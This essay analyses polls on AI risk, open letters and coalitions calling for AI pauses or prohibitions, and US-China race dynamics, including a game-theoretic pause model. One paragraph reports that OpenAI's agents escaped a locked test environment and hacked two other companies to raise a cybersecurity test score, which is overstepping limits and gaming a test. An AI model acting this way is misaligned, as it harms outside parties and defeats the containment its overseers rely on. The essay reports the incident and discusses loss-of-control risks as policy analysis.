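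International cooperation on AI has majority support, but less than rules at home do. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against, the lowest support among the fifteen safety measures it compared by party. Support is higher for a treaty on a more specific danger. After the University of Maryland had Americans consider arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency, 74% were in favour. Support had fallen from 81% in 2024, but it was still almost identical among Republicans and Democrats. In FLI's poll, international scientific organisations were people's first choice to decide whether anyone should develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind.

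When a poll question also mentions safety, naming China has less effect than politicians' speeches might suggest. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would accept stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

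More people favor developing AI quickly when a pollster raises only the threat from China. A few years ago, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support rose by 14 points to 33%, still a minority. But 74% of people, including two-thirds of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Advocates of a treaty would probably have to persuade them that inspectors could catch cheating.

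Much less is known about opinion inside China, where foreign organisations need official approval to commission social surveys. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. People who like today's products could also still want a ban on superintelligence, so the survey gives little idea of how many Chinese people would support a treaty.

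### Why so few people act

Campaigning takes much more time than agreeing with a pollster, and people have other things to do with that time. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, argues that the cause "has public support, but it isn't a priority". As evidence, Wilson cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all.

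People are more worried now. In September 2026, 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. In Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. But other worries about AI compete for their attention. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm on their own, by 52% to 33%. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and that 31% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Data centres are easier to campaign against than superintelligence because each has a specific location and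 a planning meeting.

People who want AI slowed down can't easily vote for it either, because they may not know which candidate would do it. According to Labow, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party were split almost evenly.

Many people also know too little about AI to feel entitled to demand anything. In FLI's poll, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. Bryson Gillette scored each respondent on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. But the questions included whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone inclined to believe the worst about AI would have scored higher. The gap therefore doesn't show that knowledge makes people worry. Among people who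 described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

Wilson tested whether a short explanation of AI risk would change people's minds. After reading one of four such explanations, 79% of 100 participants said they were more concerned than before. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and no comparison group read an unrelated text. Participants also answered the questions immediately after reading, so the study cannot show whether their concern lasted even a week or led them to act.

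Even a worried and well-informed person may think that one letter cannot matter. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an aim their members share because everyone gets the benefit whether or not they helped. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and one letter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether governments sign it. The letter reduces the writer's own risk of dying by only one in a hundred million, but across eight billion people it saves 80 lives on average. Both numbers are invented, and the true chance could be far smaller, but they show how a person could reasonably write out of concern for others even when self-interest gives them little reason to. Many Americans felt just as powerless about the atomic bomb in 1946.

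Some people think restraint by their own country would achieve nothing because the other side would carry on. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which said that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Public beliefs about who is ahead may strengthen this view. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. MIRI's drafters assume that the United States leads. Someone who believes China leads has little reason to want an American halt but good reason to want a treaty, which would restrain China too. Campaigners who ask only for a "pause" may lose such people without noticing.

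### Do people know how many others agree?

People may also stay quiet because they mistakenly think they are in a minority. Such pluralistic ignorance can affect whole countries as well as professions. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked more than 6,000 Americans whether they supported measures such as a carbon tax, and what percentage of other Americans they thought did. Between 66% and 80% supported the measures, but the average guess was 37–43%. Some 80–90% of respondents guessed too low.

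Most Americans held the majority view but thought they were in the minority. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess near 50%, which would make any large majority look smaller than it is. This cannot fully explain the error, because the average guesses were below 50%.

None of the AI polls above reports what respondents thought other people wanted, so they cannot show whether Americans make the same mistake about AI. If people underestimated the 64% in FLI's poll by the same proportion, they would guess about 35%. The error may be smaller for AI, though. Climate policy has divided the two parties for decades, and people may underestimate support for it because they have heard so much opposition. They have heard less about AI, and the parties differ less on it. A pollster could test this by adding a question to any of these surveys about what respondents think other people want.

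It would help campaigners to know whether people underestimate support for controlling AI. Andre, Boneva and colleagues, in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that telling Americans how many others were trying to fight global warming made them more willing to act themselves. If people do underestimate support for controlling AI, publishing honest polls might have the same effect. An exaggerated figure such as Tegmark's 95% could also work for a while, but people who later learned how he arrived at it might doubt the 64% as well.

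### What campaigners ask people to do

Campaigners usually start with small requests. ControlAI's website helps visitors write to their elected representatives. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, also asks supporters to hand out leaflets, form local groups and attend protests. A few people have gone much further. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

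Far fewer people campaign than express support in polls. About 60 people came to PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, which was one of the group's largest protests at the time. Even signing a petition online is much rarer than agreeing with it. FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, gathered over 30,000 signatures, according to Roussel and colleagues. In a YouGov poll, about 60% of American adults supported such a pause, which corresponds to roughly 155 million people. Even if every signer had been American, that would be about one signature for every 5,000 people who agreed.

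Low turnout can discourage other people from coming. Experts may wait to sign until enough colleagues have, and citizens deciding whether to join a protest may look at the size of the last one. On 5 October 2026, a few supporters of AI restrictions held up signs outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Three days later, Ortutay and Sanders reported on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Their story ran with a photograph of the supporters, whom the caption described as "a small group of people".

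## How are coalitions built around a signed statement?

Signing a statement takes a minute, and a list of famous names can get coverage in newspapers that would ignore a small protest. Since 2023, campaigners have gathered signatures for a series of statements. The five best known differ a good deal in what the signers wanted and from whom.

### Five statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the earliest of these statements, an open letter, in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, who included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The letter was several paragraphs long and also covered watermarks, legal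 liability and research funding. Pranksters added false names, including Xi Jinping's, and FLI had to hold back new signatures while it checked them.

That May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signers: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

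In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the French group CeSIA and two partners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits for AI, with strong enforcement. The organisers said in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) that they had reached beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. At least one signer, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, came from the AI industry, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

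A month later, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than its first. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

CAIS organised the most recent of the five, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that builds better AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

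| Statement | Organiser | What the signers asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A six-month halt by all laboratories, or else a government moratorium | Over 30,000 |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | CAIS | Worldwide priority for reducing the risk | More than 350 at launch |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | CeSIA and partners | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 50 organisations at launch |
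| Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | A prohibition until two conditions are met | At least 71,390 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | CAIS | Rejection of the company's "attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000 by 24 November 2026 |

These totals are hard to compare. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) texts online, while the Red Lines organisers listed prominent people and institutions. FLI's total for 2025 also includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Many of the other names came early, with FLI already advertising more than 15,000 on launch day. The statement on Anthropic grew more slowly. It had about 430 names on its second evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and over 1,000 five days later.

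### Writing something people will sign

Organisers can hardly change the wording once people have signed, because they would have to go back to every signer. It is safer to settle the text first with the people whose names will attract others. Someone who circulated the superintelligence statement in private believed that FLI had secured some of its best-known signers before the text went any further. Another campaigner remembered CAIS spending a long time revising its 2023 sentence. Both were describing other people's drafting, so the details are uncertain.

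Recruiting in private also protects early signers, because the organisers don't publish the list until it is long, so nobody is ever the only public signer. A conditional pledge offers the same protection, but private recruitment requires signers to trust the organisers to wait.

Keeping a statement to one sentence helps because every extra claim puts some people off signing. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each claim deters one in ten of the people who would otherwise sign, and that their objections are unrelated. A text with one claim would keep 90% of the possible signers, while a text with seven would keep 0.9⁷, or about 48%. FLI's letter of March 2023 had at least seven claims that a sympathetic reader might dispute.

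FLI put the reasons for its 2025 demand in a separate introduction above the statement. They range from people losing their economic role to human extinction, so a signer who cares about jobs and one who cares about survival can support the same prohibition without agreeing on why. Signers can also publish their own versions. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi announced that he had signed and added his own condition that the risk of everyone dying should first become very low.

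CAIS in 2023 and FLI in 2025 both wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A senator who reads a confidential survey learns what experts think, but can't be sure that any colleague has read it. A public list of names removes that doubt, at least among people who follow the news.

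The mix of names also matters. Hardin, announcing the superintelligence statement for FLI, listed Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Opponents could not easily accuse a retired admiral of neglecting national defence, or call a ban left-wing when Bannon had signed. Celebrities bring publicity. Fox News, the *Guardian* and the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA all covered the launch.

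The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A prince's signature shows that concern has spread beyond the people who study the subject, although it isn't evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence. That broader concern is useful to a politician who wonders whether voters would understand a ban.

Some organisers have since recruited institutions. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI. A teachers' union has members in every congressional district and staff who already know the legislators. If the union uses them, its endorsement could help more than a film star's.

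### What a broad coalition leaves out

Of the five groups of signers, only the Red Lines signers explicitly asked governments for an international agreement. They listed the dangers but did not say where the lines should be. FLI's 2025 signers wanted a much more drastic measure, a prohibition on superintelligence, but did not say who should impose it, how a court would recognise superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

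This allowed quite different readings of the same sentence. In FLI's press release, Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's version is easier for a cautious expert to support. But if the two men wrote a law together, they would have to decide what happens when a company claims to have met the requirement.

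The heads of AI companies have been more willing to sign weaker texts. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction sentence, which committed them to nothing in particular, but did not sign the prohibition. In July 2026 Amodei signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause"; they wanted to be able to slow down later.

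That modest request attracted people who might have refused a bolder one. Neel Nanda signed it, although he had thought a general ban had no realistic chance, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI signed too. The organisers also let employees withhold their names. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared and counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by early August.

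The coalition behind *The MisAnthropic Statement* is broad for another reason, which is that its signers asked governments for nothing. Tegmark therefore signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Even Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the 2023 survey on extinction, signed the statement.

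The signers' claim that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation" probably helped, because people who want more regulation and people who want less can both sign it. Verdon's allies could take it to mean that the company wants burdensome rules that would crush smaller rivals, while CAIS, according to Constantin, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. But a legislator can't tell from the complaint which way to vote.

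A strong demand can still attract many signatures, as FLI's 2025 statement shows, but it tends to lose the support of people who would have to carry it out.

### Why none of them asks for a world government

The simplest explanation is that many of the signers would have left if the statement had called for a global authority. Bannon has spent years attacking "globalists", and it is hard to imagine him endorsing one. A retired American commander might have left too. The organisers would have gained few signers in return, because few people want a world government and most of those could already sign the existing text.

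FLI's statement left enforcement open, so someone who wants a world government can sign beside someone who wants only an American law, and each can hope the prohibition will take the form they prefer. The Red Lines signers were more specific and asked for limits that build on "existing global frameworks".

Time was also an obstacle, because the Red Lines organisers gave governments fifteen months, which was too short to set up a world government. Atomic scientists in Chicago had prioritised controls on the bomb over world government for much the same reason, according to Citizens for Global Solutions, the successor to the United World Federalists.

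Leaving enforcement out of a statement keeps a coalition together only until someone has to draft an agreement. MIRI's draft agreement had to specify who could inspect a reluctant country and who could bomb it, and many people who would sign FLI's one-sentence statement would surely reject some of those terms.

### Where coalitions come apart

The pause letter of 2023 divided people who worried about AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for a critical paper on language models, replied within days that FLI had focused on imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and gathered power. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose how they built their systems, and a six-month pause would have done little about these problems.

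Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has similarly complained that Anthropic, since its first safety policy, has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The complaint has force because time and political attention are limited, and a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for people wrongly denied benefits by a faulty system. But someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility within ten years can hardly agree to deal with chatbot errors first.

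Later organisers have tried to accommodate both groups. The Red Lines launch release mentioned large-scale disinformation as well as engineered pandemics. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, more than 60 organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, so support for a halt is no longer limited to people motivated by fear of extinction. Nate Soares and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement, both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, though they can agree on an opponent more easily than on priorities.

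Supporters of a ban and supporters of slower steps disagree about whether a halt should wait for the tools to verify it. Those who favour slower steps can point out that no halt will hold unless governments can check it, so the tools must come first. The employees said in their July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace. A supporter of an immediate ban could answer that companies will keep training while the tools are being built, and that governments know enough about large data centres to start now. Both could be right, in which case some training would continue despite an early halt, but the halt might still gain some time.

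The most bitter dispute is over whether to work with AI companies or denounce them, and Anthropic is at the centre of it. In June 2026 the company urged the leading laboratories to agree on a worldwide pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The next month its staff supplied 533 (47%) of the first 1,134 signatures on the employees' letter. In November CAIS organised a statement against Anthropic, whose leaders had signed CAIS's one-sentence statement of 2023.

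Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog Midas Project, signed it. In July he had told Nolan that the agreement among rival companies' staff was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". A person can believe the employees and distrust their employer without contradiction, as Jacob Coxon did. He signed the July letter as an Anthropic researcher and resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

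Anthropic defended itself at that time by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Experts also told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals. This is a fair reason to want a common rule, but it does not address the charge that Anthropic weakened its own promises. CAIS says that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, the only ones that did not depend on its rivals.

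Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell, all leading advocates of the 2025 prohibition, had signed FLI's statement but were not among the named signers at the November launch. They may have disagreed with singling out one company, or CAIS may not have asked them in time. A campaign against Anthropic could make its worried employees less willing to cooperate with outsiders, though it might encourage others to leave as Coxon did.

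The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described its role inconsistently. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the statement. The signatures are genuine either way, but a coalition looks more spontaneous when its organiser appears to be just another member.

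### What critics say about letters

The most common criticism of these statements is that they are vague, and this is largely true. Nolan called the July letter "notably careful and slightly vague", and the Red Lines statement didn't specify any red lines. Organisers reply that signers only need to show that a problem deserves action, and that officials can work out the details. The people who privately circulated another short statement in 2025 said they had in mind a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Leaving the details to officials is reasonable for a petition, but governments could make the CFC ban work because everybody knew exactly which chemicals it covered.

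Vague wording also lets politicians add their own demands. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the employees' letter a week after it appeared. The signers had asked for help developing tools, but he said the recent incidents showed a need for "clear, mandatory rules". An opponent of regulation could have endorsed the same letter and asked for more research.

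Another charge is that warnings serve the companies that sign them. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". As Fortune (2026) explains the idea, Amodei's company, Anthropic, would use fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, eliminating start-ups and freely downloadable models. Anthropic has denied wanting to ban such models, according to Willison.

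How well the charge fits depends on the statement. An executive who signed the extinction sentence gave up nothing and, in effect, told investors how powerful the product was. A prohibition on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, since several of them exist to build it. The July letter is somewhere in between, because a verified slowdown would bind every company, but the leaders would start it ahead of the others and would probably help to write the rules.

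### Did any of these statements change anything?

No laboratory announced a six-month pause in 2023. Musk had already registered a new AI company, xAI, that March, and he launched it publicly in July. But in April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act answered with a letter of their own. They found some of FLI's warnings too alarmist but shared its main concern, and they promised rules for the most powerful models. The Act passed in 2024 with such rules. This is probably the best evidence that any of the five affected a law, but it is weak, because the members were already debating such models before FLI wrote, and ChatGPT's success had made the subject hard to avoid.

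The extinction sentence reached heads of government quickly. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced the first international summit on AI safety. He might have held the summit anyway, since he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss AI's dangers several days before CAIS published the sentence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament.

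The Red Lines campaign has influenced how UN officials talk. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, adopted the term and called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But governments are about to miss the deadline. With five weeks left, the UN secretary-general urged them to set up safeguards within another year, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported.

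No country has enacted the prohibition that FLI's signers demanded in 2025. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it, and its similar aim does not show that the statement led to it. The statement against Anthropic did not visibly deter investors. The next day, the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Hiscott and Hendrycks call the largest public offering ever. This is a strict test of the statement's influence, because investors had very little time to react and the signers had a wider audience in mind.

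On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees published their letter a week later.

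## Does rivalry between the two countries rule out a treaty?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic again asked the United States and China to slow AI development together. Both governments dismissed the idea within days, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). The objection campaigners in Washington hear most often is that China would take advantage of any halt.

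### The case against stopping

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump about a slowdown. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

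Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, expects the winner of the AI race to spread its values along with its technology. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he warns that if China won, it would use AI for "global surveillance and control". Cruz once asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over the world, and Musk put the chance at 10–20% within ten years. According to Tribune News Service, Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

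At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and that the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power". Quaggin reported that both parties at the hearing wanted to keep the American lead (*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, 2026). Democrats had used similar language before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell as saying "we want to win against China".

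Most of these politicians were arguing against stopping alone, and supporters of a treaty usually agree with them. The objection from rivalry is harder to answer when both countries have promised to stop, because each could still gain by running a secret project while the other kept its word, and both would know this.

Countries have survived a good deal of cheating on earlier treaties. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly went on developing germ weapons on a huge scale, but those weapons did not decide the Cold War. Superintelligence might immediately decide the contest between the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). If he is right, a country that discovered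 the cheating too late could do nothing about it. The United States would also find it harder to cheat because its press is freer. An American engineer could tell a reporter about a secret project, but a Chinese engineer who did the same could expect to go to prison.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. He argues that the United States could use part of its lead for safety research and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

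Some people who distrust China want limits anyway. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee in June 2025 that America would out-compete China, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He thought a deal might be possible if each side could verify it (Beall, 2025). In December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI models and an end to chip sales to China (Popli, 2026). Her proposal would hold China back while America paused, but only for as long as Chinese companies could not get enough chips elsewhere, and it would hardly encourage Beijing to sign a treaty.

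### When a halt serves both countries

Roussel and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to test whether racing is always the selfish choice. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses develops the technology more slowly but completely safely. A state that races develops it faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology.

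Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival who stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. A state's expected payoff is therefore:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state would keep control of its own superintelligence, and r is the same chance for its rival. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

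Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and loss of control is five times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 5). A government with these values would accept at most a one-in-six chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory. If both states pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. With technological uncertainty (σ) set to 0.1 in the model, a state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning. Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The table gives the American payoff first in each cell.

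| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| United States races | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

The United States does much better by pausing if China pauses, but slightly better by racing if China races. The same is true for China, so there are two stable outcomes, in which either both pause or both race. Both governments prefer the first, but to reach it, each has to believe that the other will pause.

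For equal rivals competing for everything, a joint pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6. Once C reaches about 8.9, each state would pause even if it knew the other was racing. These thresholds are easier to judge as the risk of catastrophe a government would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. A government that would accept more than 39% will race, one that would accept less than 10% will pause whatever its rival does, and one in between will pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

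### What reverses the result

Suppose both governments think racing carries only a 5% chance of losing control but is just as fast. A lone racer now gets 0.82 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 5), or 0.57, more than the 0.50 from a joint pause. If its rival races, a state gets 0.23 by racing and −0.02 by pausing. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.23 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that opponents of a treaty describe.

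Roussel and colleagues assume that a country gains less speed if it takes less risk. If so, a country that raced alone and took a 5% risk would win only 62% of the time, and the joint pause would survive. Rivalry therefore threatens a treaty most when a country can go much faster by taking only a little risk.

A smaller prize has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk is again 15%, but the loser would still enjoy half the benefits of a safe win (W = 0.5). Each state would do better by pausing even if the other raced, with a payoff of −0.08 instead of −0.11. Some analysts expect a small prize because they think spies would soon erode any lead.

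Trump's argument from America's lead doesn't fit the model well. Suppose the United States is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both countries raced or both paused. It would then gain by pausing as long as China did too, however mild a catastrophe would be, because it would keep its lead and avoid the risk. China would be harder to persuade, because racing would be its best chance of catching up. It would join only if C were at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals.

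This fits the reaction in China. According to Forlini, people there have seen the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". American negotiators may therefore have to offer China something in return for staying behind, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI.

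The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, a pause ends with one state safely winning, while MIRI's draft would stop anyone from winning for as long as the danger lasted. A government content with its present position might prefer having no winner to an even chance of total victory or total defeat, but an ambitious one might not. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about next year than about the next century. They expect that more competitors would make a joint pause harder to sustain.

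They are also too hopeful about governments' attitudes. They cite Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several countries founded over the next year, as evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The politicians quoted above seem to think that C is low, that losing control is unlikely, or both.

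### The dangers of winning, losing and fighting

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer the same objection with historical and political arguments. They think a race would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI.

The first danger will not persuade many people who want to race, since a country that fears losing can also respond by trying harder.

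The second argument has more force. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would push both countries to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for launching missiles if its leaders were dead. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily measure AI, so each side might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might also attack if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself and feared that it would soon be helpless.

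They admit there are reasons to doubt this. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Taiwan adds to the danger. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to building AGI with chips made there.

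These risks also weaken Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked, and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Its leaders would also have to use the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, and they add that an American monopoly could as easily help a dictator in the United States as defeat a foreign one.

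Loss of control matters most to their argument, because winning the race would be pointless if the winner lost control of its AI. If killer robots had escaped human control, it would hardly matter to their victims who had built them, though Cruz assumes in his joke that American ones would still in some sense be American. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two co-authors, who fear that officials might nevertheless "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model, a government that thought this way might still join a pause if it accepted a 15% risk of losing control, but not if it accepted 40%.

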